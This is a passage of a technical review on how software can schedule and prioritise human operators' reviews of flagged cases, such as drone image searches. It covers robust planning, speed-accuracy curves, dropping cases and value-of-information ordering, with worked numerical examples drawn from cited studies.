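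Bertuccelli and colleagues treated image searches as a knapsack problem. Each search had a reward and an expected duration, and the goal was to collect as much reward as possible within a fixed mission time. When they planned with average durations and then drew actual durations at random, the total reward in one example was almost 10% less than planned. In some settings, the total fell short of the plan up to 40% of the time.

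The reward was also uncertain. In the earlier experiments, the longer a search lasted, the less likely it was to end in a correct detection. In one example, the target with the highest reward, 7.4, takes an average of 118 time units to search, and the fitted chance of success at that duration is only about 11%. With 250 units available, a plan based on the stated rewards includes this target and one other, for a total of 14.3, but the expected total is only about 3.2 after allowing for failed searches. Three quicker searches have a lower stated total of 12.4 but an expected total of about 5. Even when the time spent on each case is fixed, the chance of a correct answer can change which cases belong in the plan.

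### Planning for slow reviews

Bertuccelli and Cummings (2011), in *Scenario-based robust scheduling for collaborative human-UAV visual search tasks*, tested a plan that allows for slow searches. Their simplest model has one time limit for the whole mission instead of a deadline for each case. The ordinary plan replaces every uncertain search time with its average and selects the cases that

maximise total reward, subject to total average search time ≤ mission time.

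The robust plan uses many sampled scenarios instead. In each scenario, the software draws a search time for every case from the log-normal distribution. It then selects the cases that

maximise total reward − β × worst overrun,

where the worst overrun is the longest time by which the selected cases exceed the mission time in any scenario. It is zero if they always fit. The designer sets β, the penalty per unit of overrun.

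Suppose the mission lasts 100 seconds and the software is comparing two selections. The larger has three cases with a total reward of 30, which together take 80, 95 or 130 seconds depending on the scenario, so its worst overrun is 30 seconds. The smaller has two cases with a total reward of 20, which together take at most 85 seconds, so it scores 20 whatever the value of β. The larger selection scores higher when β is 0.2 (30 − 6 = 24) but lower when β is 0.5 (30 − 15 = 15).

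Because the penalty depends on the worst scenario sampled, sampling more scenarios tends to make the plan more cautious. A log-normal distribution has no upper limit, so a larger sample is likely to contain a slower search than any in a smaller sample. Bertuccelli and Cummings note that choosing the number of scenarios remains an open problem.

In a fuller version of the model, pictures become available at different times because drones arrive late or lose their connection. The software then chooses which pictures the operator will search and in what order. The operator can start a search only when its picture is available and the previous search is finished.

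In the first simulations, all cases were available from the start, and only reward collected before time ran out counted. With a moderate β, the robust plan collected roughly twice as much reward as the ordinary plan in short missions, where the ordinary plan often overran, and about 7% more in longer ones. When β was too high, the robust plan did worse than the ordinary one because it left out cases that the operator would usually have had time to review.

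A separate test with different start times gave another picture. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the results were:

| Plan | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average search times | 16.99 | 2.25 |
| Robust plan | 14.99 | 0.12 |

Here the robust plan earned 12% less reward on average, but its results varied much less. The ordinary plan exceeded the mission time in 16.8% of runs, while the robust plan very rarely did. In a run two standard deviations below each plan's own average, the reward would be about 12.5 for the ordinary plan and about 14.75 for the robust plan.

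Which plan is better depends on what the rewards measure. If they measure expected losses avoided, and a loss counts the same whenever it occurs, the plan with the higher average is better, however much its results vary. A steadier plan is worth a lower average when one very bad mission does more harm than several slightly disappointing ones. Bertuccelli and Cummings also suggest that operators may lose trust in a planner whose schedules often prove impossible. This would be another reason for caution, but they did not test whether it happens.

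### Replanning after each review

Both plans stay fixed once the mission begins, though software could revise them after every review. In the five-case example, suppose C has just taken 31 seconds. An operator who keeps to the plan finishes A at 61 seconds and D at 101, both one second late. If software recalculated the plan at 31 seconds, A could no longer meet its deadline, so the operator would go straight to D, finishing it at 71 seconds, and then to B, finishing it at 131.

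Research on the stochastic knapsack problem, in which each item's size becomes known only after it is packed, gives bounds on how much such revisions can gain. *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) compares policies that react to each size with plans fixed in advance. It shows that when an item that does not fit forfeits only its own reward, the best reacting policy can earn at least 1.37 times as much as the best fixed plan on some sets of items. Earlier work had shown that it can never earn more than four times as much. These bounds describe extreme cases, so they do not predict what a drone operator would gain. They also assume one time limit shared by all cases and known distributions of review times.

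Revising the plan a few times may capture much of the benefit. Barak and Talgam-Cohen also studied a harsher version of the problem, in which exceeding the capacity forfeits the entire reward, as when a drone runs out of battery before bringing its samples home. In that version, being able to check the remaining capacity and change the plan just once can raise the expected reward by up to 69%.

Bertuccelli and Cummings left combining robust planning with replanning for later work. Replanning reduces the need for a large safety margin, because the software can drop a case when a review runs long. The initial selection still matters, because replanning cannot recover time already spent on a case that should have been left out of the plan.

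### What simulated operators leave out

Bertuccelli and Cummings compared the two plans only in simulation, although they had intended to add results from human operators. They drew search times from a distribution fitted to human data, so the variation is realistic. But the simulated operator always accepts the order and never changes pace because of the schedule, while real operators may rush when they see a deadline approaching or refuse to leave a picture unresolved.

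The model also draws each search time independently, so a slow search doesn't make the next one more likely to be slow. But a tired operator, or one working in poor visibility, may be slow on every case. Fast searches would then offset slow ones less often, and a plan that assumes independent times would overrun by more than the simulation predicts.

Comparisons with unaided operators have a similar weakness. In the 2010 simulations, optimised schedules earned about 5% more than a simulated operator when searches were long relative to the mission and about 20% more when they were shorter. Based on earlier studies, the simulations assumed that the operator always took the most rewarding case that would still fit. A person who noticed a better combination of cases would narrow the gap.

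People can also improve on a planner in ways that its model does not include. Cummings, How and colleagues found in an experiment that human guidance of automated planners improved the performance of a network of unmanned vehicles by up to 50%. The mission combined searching, tracking and attacking targets, so the figure does not measure the value of reordering a queue of pictures. Still, the result shows that a simulation without people can miss an effect larger than the 12% difference in average reward between the ordinary and robust plans.

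## How long to spend on each case and which to leave unanswered

The rules so far assume that each case needs a certain review time, known or random, and that an operator gains nothing from a review stopped early. In practice, an operator can stop early and accept a higher risk of error. When time is short, software could shorten every review or cancel some. The better choice depends on how accuracy grows with review time.

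### How accuracy grows with viewing time

Scheduling researchers often assume that an operator's accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as time spent on a case increases. Accuracy improves little at first, then climbs steeply, then barely improves. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010) take this curve from two psychological models in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*.

The first, published by R. W. Pew in 1969, is a logistic curve. If an object is hostile, the chance that the operator says so after t seconds is

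p₀ ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × t − b))),

where exp(x) means e to the power x. The curve levels off at p₀, a sets how steeply it rises, and b ÷ a is the time at which it is halfway up.

The second, the drift-diffusion model, describes how a decision forms. Evidence accumulates as a running total that drifts upwards at an average rate β if the object is hostile, while random noise of strength σ pushes it up and down. When time runs out, the operator says "hostile" if the total is above a threshold η. The drift grows in proportion to time and the noise only in proportion to its square root, so the chance of a correct answer is

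Φ((β × t − η) ÷ (σ × √t)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With β and σ both 1 and a threshold of 4, the chance is 0.1% after one second, 50% after four and 95% after nine.

The S shape comes from the threshold, because a short look rarely produces enough evidence to cross it. An operator with no initial leaning has a different curve. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, give a version of the formula that includes the operator's belief before looking. With β = 0.5 and σ = 1, it gives these chances of a correct answer:

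| Viewing time | Operator starts at even odds | Operator starts 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% | 90% |
| 1 s | 69% | 90.1% |
| 4 s | 84% | 93.0% |
| 9 s | 93% | 96.6% |

When the operator starts at even odds, the first second is the most useful and each later second adds less, so the curve is concave. An operator who starts out 90% sure gains almost nothing from the first second, because so little evidence rarely overturns the initial belief. The S shape is therefore more plausible when the operator has a strong expectation, perhaps from seeing the software's label, than when the operator starts at even odds.

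### Why some cases should get no time

Suppose an operator has N identical cases and T seconds. Each correct answer earns one point, while wrong and missing answers earn nothing, and f(t) is the chance of a correct answer after t seconds. The theorem of Srivastava, Carli, Bullo and Langbort says that the operator should divide the time equally among m of the cases and ignore the rest, choosing m to

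maximise m × f(T ÷ m).

Their example has ten cases, 30 seconds and the curve f(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(t − 5))), which reaches 50% at five seconds.

| Cases reviewed | Time for each | Chance each is right | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 s | 99.3% | 2.98 |
| 4 | 7.5 s | 92.4% | 3.70 |
| 5 | 6 s | 73.1% | 3.66 |
| 6 | 5 s | 50.0% | 3.00 |
| 10 | 3 s | 11.9% | 1.19 |

With 30 seconds for ten cases, the best plan is to drop six and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four. This yields about three times as many correct answers as spending three seconds on every case.

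For example, an operator with six seconds for two cases can expect 0.24 correct answers by spending three seconds on each, but about 0.73 by spending all six on one, because the extra three seconds fall on the steep part of the curve. With a concave curve, the first seconds on a new case always add more than further seconds on an old one. If the curve were 1 − exp(−t ÷ 5), two three-second reviews would yield 0.90 correct answers and one six-second review only 0.70. The best plan would then be to give all ten cases equal time.

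The proof starts from the fact that, in the best plan, an extra moment must be worth the same on every case reviewed. Otherwise, the operator could gain by moving time from one case to another. The value of an extra moment is the slope of the S-shaped curve, which rises and then falls, so the same slope occurs at two different times. Stopping at the earlier time would end the review while looking is still becoming more productive. The operator should therefore stop at the later time on every case reviewed, which means spending the same amount of time on each.

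This last step works for the logistic curve but can fail for a curve that flattens abruptly, although Srivastava and colleagues state the theorem for all S-shaped curves. Suppose accuracy is (t ÷ 10)² up to ten seconds and barely rises afterwards, and the operator has 15 seconds for two cases. Splitting the time equally yields 1.13 correct answers on average, and spending all 15 seconds on one case yields about 1. An unequal split, with ten seconds on one case and five on the other, yields 1.25.

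The near-tie between four and five cases also depends on wrong answers carrying no penalty. If each wrong answer cancelled a right one, four cases would score 3.39 and five only 2.31, while a rushed look at all ten would score −7.6. Dropping a case also carries a risk, since the default action may be wrong.

Laboratory experiments support a slightly different curve. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews research going back to the nineteenth century and describes the curve commonly fitted to the data, in which accuracy stays at chance level for a short period and then rises, gradually slowing towards a limit. This initial dead time can still make it worthwhile to drop cases. Suppose the share of correct answers is zero during the dead time and then follows the concave curve used above. An operator with ten cases and 30 seconds in total does best to review only four cases if the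 dead time is three seconds, but all ten if it is 0.3 seconds.

In one experiment that Heitz describes, people had between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds to answer, so their dead time was a fraction of a second. A drone operator who must open a picture and work out where the camera is pointing probably has a longer dead time. Whether to drop cases may depend more on the length of this dead time than on the exact shape of the curve.

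### Waiting costs and new arrivals

The theorem gives the operator a fixed block of time and ignores any harm from waiting. In a second model, Srivastava and colleagues give every unfinished case the same constant cost rate, c. If k cases are unfinished, including the current one, a review of t seconds costs c × k × t. The operator should therefore choose the time that

maximises f(t) − c × k × t.

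With ten cases, the same curve and c = 0.02, the formula gives these times:

| Unfinished cases | Best time for the next case |
|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8 or 7 | None (drop it) |
| 6 | 6.8 s |
| 5 | 7.1 s |
| 4 | 7.3 s |
| 3 | 7.7 s |
| 2 | 8.1 s |
| 1 | 8.9 s |

The operator drops four cases at once and then slows down as the queue empties. As the queue grows, the time per case shrinks to 6.8 seconds and then jumps to zero. A review on this curve produces the most correct answers per second, 0.126, when it lasts about 6.8 seconds. With seven unfinished cases, the total delay penalty is 0.14 per second, so no review is worthwhile. With six, the penalty is 0.12, so a review is just worthwhile. On a concave curve, the time would shrink smoothly to zero, and the operator would look briefly at many cases before dropping any.

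Cases that arrive during a review add to the waiting penalty. If cases arrive at a rate of λ per second, an average of λ × t arrive during a review of t seconds, and each waits about t ÷ 2 seconds for the review to end. At a penalty of c per case per second, this adds c × λ × t² ÷ 2. With one arrival every two seconds and c = 0.01, four cases arrive during an eight-second review and wait an average of four seconds each, which adds 0.16.

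A long review also lengthens the queue for later cases, so the software has to plan ahead. In the simulations, it plans the next ten reviews but applies only the first, then checks how many cases have arrived and plans again. When cases arrive faster, it shortens reviews to a minimum useful length and then cancels them, as it does when the penalty for waiting is higher. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the operator does best when a new case arrives just as the previous review ends. A system that can adjust how many cases it flags could aim for that rate, though no one would see the cases it stopped flagging.

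### Cases that differ

Real cases vary in difficulty and importance. Srivastava and Bullo (2011), in *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, give each case its own S-shaped curve and an importance weight. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, as is choosing cases by deadline, but they offer a quick approximation.

The software first sets a threshold for the operator's time, in reward per second. For each case, it finds the point on the flattening part of the curve where one more second would add exactly that much reward. Each case then has a fixed review time and reward, so choosing among them becomes an ordinary knapsack problem. The software ranks the cases by reward per second and takes them from the top until the next one does not fit in the time available. If that case is worth more than all those chosen so far, the software takes it instead. It searches for a suitable threshold and gives any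 time left over to the most useful remaining case. The result is always worth at least half as much as the best possible plan, and in a ten-case example it matched the best plan.

*Adaptive Attention Allocation in Human-Robot Systems* (Srivastava, Surana and Bullo, 2012) adds conditions that a working system would need. Some cases are mandatory, the operator gets rest periods, and the software never allots less time than the operator would naturally take. The software can therefore lengthen or cancel a review but cannot hurry it. This last condition is easier on operators, but it gives up much of the benefit of time limits when the queue is crowded.

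### Measuring the curve

All these methods depend on the curve, and Srivastava and colleagues left estimating it as an open problem. An error in either direction loses correct answers. Suppose the software follows the four-case plan because its curve reaches 50% accuracy at five seconds. If the true figure is seven seconds, the plan yields 2.49 correct answers, whereas three longer reviews would have yielded 2.86. If the true figure is three seconds, the plan yields 3.96, but seven shorter reviews would have yielded 5.48.

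Estimating the curve from records of past reviews can be badly misleading. In the drone searches described earlier, longer searches succeeded less often, and the fitted chance of finding the target dropped below 80% after 25 seconds (Bertuccelli, Pellegrino and Cummings, 2010, *Choice Modeling of Relook Tasks for UAV Search Missions*). The operators chose when to stop and probably spent longest on the hardest pictures, so this drop does not show that looking longer makes people less accurate. If easy pictures take 10 seconds and people get 95% of them right, while hard ones take 30 seconds and people get 60% right, recorded accuracy falls with time even if extra time helps on every picture.

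Heitz explains that accuracy can rise, fall or stay flat as the time a person chooses to take increases, depending on whether their errors tend to be slower or faster than their correct answers. An experimenter therefore has to impose time limits to find out what extra time does. Three limits are enough to fit a curve, and many studies use five to eight. For a drone system, this would mean interrupting operators after different amounts of time on comparable pictures, preferably in training.

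### Software that sets the pace

Gupta and Srivastava (2023), in *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search*, tested a form of machine-set timing on 100 participants recruited online and divided into five groups of 20. Each participant watched 48 short videos from a simulated underwater vehicle and pressed a key when they spotted a mine, while more videos joined a queue. A video could play slowly or three times as fast. Participants also had to react when a light turned red, and the software used their reactions to estimate their workload.

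Data from the first group showed how speed and workload affected accuracy. In the second group, participants chose the speed of each video themselves, and in the third the software chose it. The score for each video was

100 × share of mines found − 30 × false alarms − 2 × videos waiting.

The average total was 1,317 when people chose the video speed and 1,666 when the software did, an improvement of 26.5%. The software slowed the video when the queue was short and the person was probably overloaded, and otherwise played it fast. People hardly changed the speed as the queue grew. Their bonuses depended on mine detection and reaction times, so some may have given the queue less weight than the software did, which could explain part of the gain.

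The last two groups could also hand a video to an automatic detector, which the experimenters credited with a fixed 30 points, as if it found 30% of the mines. This is close to dropping a case and accepting a weak default. The software again did better, averaging 1,370 against 911 for people who made their own choices, which is 50.3% higher. But both scores were lower than in the groups without this option. People handed over videos somewhat randomly, while the software did so when the queue was long and it estimated that the person was overloaded. Gupta and Srivastava suggest that the software handed over videos too readily, since some participants in the third group stayed accurate under heavy load. A plan that drops cases relies on the operator model to predict correctly how well the person would have done on them.

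### Returning to a case later

An operator can put a difficult case back in the queue instead of dropping it for good. Queueing theorists call this a retrial queue, in which customers who leave without being served join a separate pool and may try again later. Bertuccelli and Cummings built such a model for drone searches in *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*. Their simulated operator puts a picture back whenever the search exceeds a set time. With a new target every 30 seconds on average, the operator found about half of all targets when putting back 30% of pictures. Putting back 78% lowered this to 40%, although the answers the operator gave were more accurate.

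They then ran an experiment in which 36 people each supervised six simulated drones in three 20-minute sessions. Every picture contained a target, so the only possible error was to miss it. In one session, participants had to give an answer before moving on. In another, they could put a picture back at any time, and a flashing message prompted them to do so after 25 seconds. In the third, they could put a picture back themselves, but the software did it automatically at 25 seconds. A returned picture became available again 15 seconds later. Half the participants saw a timer, which made no significant difference.

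| | No return allowed | Prompt at 25 s | Automatic return at 25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were correct | 73% | 80% | 78% |
| Mean search time | 21.8 s | 19.8 s | 18.9 s |

Both improvements in accuracy were statistically significant, but they came largely from answering fewer cases. Participants who could not put pictures back averaged 32.6 answers per session, of which 27.8% were wrong, leaving about 24 correct. With the prompt, they averaged 25.8 answers, of which 19.2% were wrong, leaving about 21 correct. The participants' stated goal was to find as large a share of all targets as possible, and the option did not help them do that. The share fell from 55% without the option to 51% with automatic returns, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

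The error rate rose from 22.7% on the first look to 41.5% on the second and 63.2% on the third. Bertuccelli and Cummings suspect that people felt pressure to settle a picture that kept coming back, and they suggest letting operators skip a picture for good or pass it to a colleague. However, only pictures the operator had been unable to settle came back, so the error rate would probably have risen even without any pressure. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Operators also saw the same picture each time, whereas a real drone could photograph the object from another angle between looks.

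The time limit also wasted effort that the theorem's plan would have saved. In the sessions with automatic returns, the software cut off 274 searches after 25 seconds each, about 16% of all the session time. The theorem's plan drops cases before the operator has spent any time on them, but this works only because all the cases are identical, so it doesn't matter which ones are dropped. With real pictures, the operator often has to look at a case to discover that it is hard. Bertuccelli and Cummings propose identifying difficult pictures in advance so that software can place them at a better point in the queue.

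## Ordering by the value of the operator's answer

Whether a picture is worth an operator's time depends on how much the operator's answer is likely to improve what the system does, not on how difficult the picture is. Decision theorists call this the value of information, which is the expected loss avoided by having the answer before acting. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and by Ronald Howard in 1966.

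If the system would do the same thing whatever the operator said, the answer has no value.

### When the operator is always right

Let p be the probability that an object is hostile, M the loss if the system misses a hostile object, and F the loss if it wrongly treats a harmless one as hostile. Without an answer, the system takes whichever action has the lower expected loss. With a perfect answer, it loses nothing. So

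value = the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × F.

| Case | Expected loss if ignored | Expected loss if treated as hostile | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 24 | 56 | 24 |
| C | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| A | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 49 | 1 |

Case A came first in both threat rankings but drops to fourth here, because even a perfect answer from the operator could prevent only the default action's expected loss of 5.

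But this ranking ignores deadlines. Following it, the operator finishes B at 60 seconds and D at 100, just in time, but C and A expire during the review of B. The two answers are worth 54 in total, while sorting by threat score per second of review got A, D and B answered, for a total of 59. Ranking by value therefore does worse here, even though it measures an answer's worth better. Dividing value by review time doesn't help, because it only moves D ahead of B, and C still expires. The operator could have answered C first and still finished D and then B in time.

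### When the operator makes mistakes

Suppose the operator is right 90% of the time, whether the object is hostile or harmless, and makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the software's. If the operator says that A is hostile, the system becomes surer of what it already believed. If the operator says that A is not hostile, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is:

0.95 × 0.1 ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68.

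At 0.68, the expected loss is 68 for ignoring the object and 32 for treating it as hostile, so the system still treats it as hostile. Neither answer changes the action, so reviewing the most threatening case in the queue has no value. The same is true of E, at the other extreme, because an answer of "hostile" raises its probability only from 0.02 to about 0.16.

For the other three cases, the system does best to follow the answer. If the operator is right with probability a, the expected loss that remains is

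(1 − a) × (p × M + (1 − p) × F).

The value of the answer is the default action's expected loss minus this amount, or zero if the result is negative.

| Case | Expected loss of default | Expected loss if the system follows the operator | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| D | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| C | 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| A | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 0 |

When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, as they are for A, the operator adds value only by being more accurate than the software on that case. For A, that means being right more than 95% of the time.

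The two zeros also assume that the system is allowed to weigh the operator's answer against its own estimate and overrule it. If the answer is binding, reviewing A is worth −5, because the operator is wrong one time in ten and the default only one time in 20. If the system needs a person's approval to treat anything as hostile, the same operator's answer about A is worth 95 − 10 = 85, so that rule puts A back at the top of the queue with no change in the picture.

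### Why uncertainty is not the same as value

A simpler rule is to start with the cases the model is least sure about. *PairAudit* (2026) uses this rule as its baseline and looks for ways to correct more errors with the same number of human reviews.

Ordering by uncertainty and ordering by value agree exactly in one situation. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, assume a perfect reviewer, reliable probabilities and an equal cost for every error and every review. The value of an answer is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the reviewer should take the cases with p closest to 0.5. The two rules also happen to put the five example cases in the same order.

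The two rankings can differ when one case has higher stakes. Suppose the loss for C were 500 if a hostile object was missed and 100 if a harmless one was treated as hostile. A perfect answer would then have a value of 50, which puts C first, although the software is 90% sure that the object is harmless. Ranking by uncertainty would leave C third.

When the two losses differ, the answer is most valuable where the two actions have the same expected loss, which is at

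p = F ÷ (M + F).

With C's original losses of 100 and 20, a perfect answer is worth most, 16.7, at a probability of 20 ÷ 120, or about 0.17. At even odds it is worth only 10, the same as at C's actual probability of 0.10. Ranking by uncertainty would put the object at even odds far ahead of C for no gain.

Some researchers measure the operator's contribution in bits of information. This counts every reduction in uncertainty as useful, even one that could not change the action. For example, an answer about A from the operator who is right 90% of the time provides about 0.12 bits but has zero value.

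Kumar, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2023), in *UAV Routing for Enhancing the Performance of a Classifier-in-the-loop*, use information in this sense to decide how long drones should film each point of interest for a remote operator. Their model starts every target at even odds and gives none of them higher stakes. The operator's chance of being right after d seconds of filming is

1 − ½ × exp(−√(d ÷ τ)),

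where τ sets how slowly accuracy improves. Filming for τ seconds makes the operator right 82% of the time, and four times as long makes it 93%. The longer look roughly doubles the information, from 0.31 to 0.64 bits. But if both kinds of error are equally costly, it raises the expected loss avoided by only 37%. A planner that maximises information would therefore favour long looks more than one that minimises losses.

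An earlier model comes closer to a military queue of flagged cases. It grew out of a US Air Force Research Laboratory project in which ground sensors along a perimeter raise alerts, a drone flies to each one, and a remote operator judges from the video whether it is a nuisance or a threat. *Bounding Procedures for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Park, Kalyanam and colleagues, 2011) describes software that decides after each loop over an alert whether the drone should circle again or move on. The reward for another loop is the extra information the operator gains, minus a penalty that grows with the longest delay at any alert. The model treats all alerts as equally important.

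Information is the right measure of an operator's answer when the aim is only to learn something. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies how to decide between two hypotheses using many items that either an AI system or a person can score. It derives the rule that AI reports should go to people in decreasing order of the information a human would add. All of those items contribute to one conclusion, whereas each flagged object in a drone operator's queue calls for its own action.

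Ordering by uncertainty has a practical advantage when the model is overconfident. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that when a reviewer can take a fixed number of cases, only the order of the scores matters. A model whose probabilities are all too extreme can still rank cases correctly by uncertainty. A value score multiplies each probability by a loss before comparing cases, so an overconfident model can put them in the wrong order.

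### Estimating what the operator would say

The worked example used one accuracy figure for every case. In practice, an operator may be nearly perfect on some pictures and no better than guessing on others. The software has to estimate the operator's accuracy on each picture before the operator has seen it.

In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) estimate the value of a person's answer with three models trained on past cases where both the person's answer and the truth are known. The first estimates the true label from the picture, the second predicts the person's answer from the picture, and the third estimates the true label from both the picture and the person's answer.

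For case D, the first model would give a 30% chance that the object is hostile. With the 90% operator, the second would give a 34% chance of hearing "hostile". The third would put the probability of a hostile object at 79% after that answer and at 4.5% after the opposite one. The system would treat the object as hostile in the first event and ignore it in the second. The expected loss is therefore

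0.34 × 0.21 × 80 + 0.66 × 0.045 × 80 ≈ 8,

compared with 24 without an answer, which gives the same value of 16 as before. Wilder and colleagues use the difference to decide whether a question is worth its cost, but software could equally sort a queue by it. They calibrate all three models, meaning that they adjust the stated probabilities to match how often each outcome occurs, since otherwise the expected losses would mean little.

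They tested the method on galaxy pictures labelled by volunteers and on tissue slides that pathologists had checked for breast cancer under time pressure. They also trained the three models together, so that the software focused on cases where a person would help little. Compared with training each model separately, this lowered the combined penalty for errors and questions on the galaxy task by 39% on average for the simplest networks and by about 9% for larger ones. The gain on the slides was smaller still, but tended to grow when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm.

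The slides also show how uneven human accuracy can be. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group of only 10% of the slides, identifiable from two features of the image. When Wilder and colleagues trained the models together, the software's error rate in this group fell from 29% to zero, but it made more errors on slides where the pathologists were almost always right. The group had only about 13 of the 127 slides, but the pattern matters for a queue. Using an average accuracy of 90% for every case would overstate the value of asking the operator about cases like these and understate it for the rest.

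If the person's answer simply replaces the model's and all errors cost the same, a shorter calculation is enough:

value = chance that the model is wrong − chance that the person is wrong.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, trained a separate network to predict each of these chances for photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect diabetic eye disease. Doctors working alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the model alone about 4%. Leaving some photographs to the model and the rest to doctors reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%. Part of this gain came from using the time the model freed to have more doctors examine each remaining photograph.

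Sorting by the model's uncertainty alone did better than using either the model or the doctors for every photograph, but worse than sorting by predictions of both the model's and the doctors' errors. Uncertainty alone picked out 35% of the photographs as a set on which the model made no mistakes, while the two predictions together picked out 44%. A ranking based on the true error rates did much better than either, so better predictions could still improve the results considerably.

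The harm from ignoring human limits shows more clearly when robots ask for help finding people. Cai and Mostofi (2016), in *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance*, trained a network on online workers' answers to predict whether a person could find someone in a given picture. Their robot, at a crossroads on a university campus, had to find one person in each direction. It could rely on its own vision, drive closer for a better picture, or send a single picture to a remote operator.

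At one crossroads, the comparison method sent the operator a picture in which people had almost no chance of finding the person. The new method drove the robot towards that person instead, and the average chance of success rose from 0.69 to 0.96. At two other crossroads, people found the person in the comparison method's picture only 27% and 12% of the time, but always did so in the new method's picture. Cai and Mostofi report that the overall success rate rose by 30% to 41% across the three crossroads. The workers knew that every picture contained a person, so the network did not learn when people raise false alarms, which would also be needed to order a drone operator's queue.

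Their result also suggests that when a picture is hard for both the software and the operator, the software should send the drone back for a closer picture before it sends the case to the operator. The first picture has low value, but a closer one could have high value.

With only two possible actions, calculating the value takes a few multiplications. The calculation becomes slow when the object could be in many places or the software plans several questions ahead. *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering* (Lore, Sweet and colleagues, 2015) speeds it up by calculating many values in advance and training a network to approximate them. In the paper's simulation, a robot chasing an intruder through a building could ask a simulated remote guard one of 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the intruder was near the dining table. The network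 chose the best question 91% of the time, and most of its mistakes came just after the intruder had moved to another room. The "best" question was the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the intruder's location, so the test shows that the network approximates the calculation accurately, but doesn't show whether using it avoids losses.

### Tests against simpler rules

*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) tested two ways of choosing which question to ask an operator. The software had to learn what a simulated operator wanted by asking what the operator would do in particular situations. One method chose the question with the highest expected gain in performance, while the other chose the situation in which the software was least certain of the operator's preferred action.

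On a grid with goals and hazards, choosing questions by value usually did better than choosing them by uncertainty, because the uncertainty method asked about places the software would seldom reach. In one setting, though, the uncertainty method did better by the fourth and fifth questions. Picking the most valuable question each time does not guarantee the most valuable set of questions. Similarly, the best single case to review may not belong in the best plan for a whole queue.

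In a simulated driving task, the uncertainty score was about 200 times faster to compute than the value score. With less than about three seconds to choose a question, checking many questions by uncertainty worked better than checking a few by value. A hybrid that shortlisted questions by uncertainty and then chose among them by value matched or beat both at every time limit. But in a queue of flagged cases, such a shortlist could drop cases that rank low on uncertainty but high on value. If C's losses were 500 and 100, C might be dropped before its value was calculated.

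Dong and colleagues more recently tested AI agents that must decide when to ask a user for clarification. A language model estimates how likely each possible user intention is, predicts the user's reply under each one, and works out how each reply would change the best action. The agent asks only if the expected gain exceeds a set penalty per question. The tasks included guessing an animal, worth 1 point if correct, and diagnosing a disease, worth 10.

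The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. The best threshold changed with the task and the cost of asking, so someone had to tune it each time. The value method needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One set of results, which combined the animal and disease tasks, shows where it failed:

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
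|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best policy was to ask nothing. The value method still asked and ended up below zero, so it probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. Overestimating the value of an answer matters when an operator is overloaded, because every review delays the others.

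*HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) tested a simulated drone with real human helpers. The drone hunted a moving target on the ground and planned its flight and its questions to the helper together, allowing for the possibility that the helper was wrong. On average, it caught the target about twice as often as a drone working alone. This is little evidence of whether choosing questions by value is better than choosing them some other way, because the comparison was with a drone that had no help, and the helpers could also volunteer information and sketch landmarks on the map.

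The closest recent test of a queue comes from a different field. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two orders for checking 720 answers of the kind an AI assistant might give about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and there was time to check 144. One order put the answers most likely to be wrong first. The other sorted them by

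chance of being wrong × how easily a reviewer could correct the error × severity ÷ cost of review.

Reviewing in either order turned up almost the same number of wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of them with the first order and about 102 with the second. The share of wrong answers left uncorrected fell from 88% to 72%. Every answer took the same effort to review, so the difference came from the other factors.

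No human reviewers took part. The researchers set the scores for severity and ease of correction by hand and used fixed rules to determine which errors counted as corrected. When they randomly changed the ease-of-correction scores by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the value order still did better in 84% of trials.

The value order caught nearly all the wrong numbers but missed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because such errors are hard to correct. It also left more error unreviewed than the simpler order did, when errors were weighted by severity. An operator's queue could develop the same gap if the software learned that people seldom recognise, for example, a partly hidden weapon. The software would put those cases last every time, and without reviews there would be no new answers to show whether the operator had improved at recognising them.

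## Rules that take the whole queue into account

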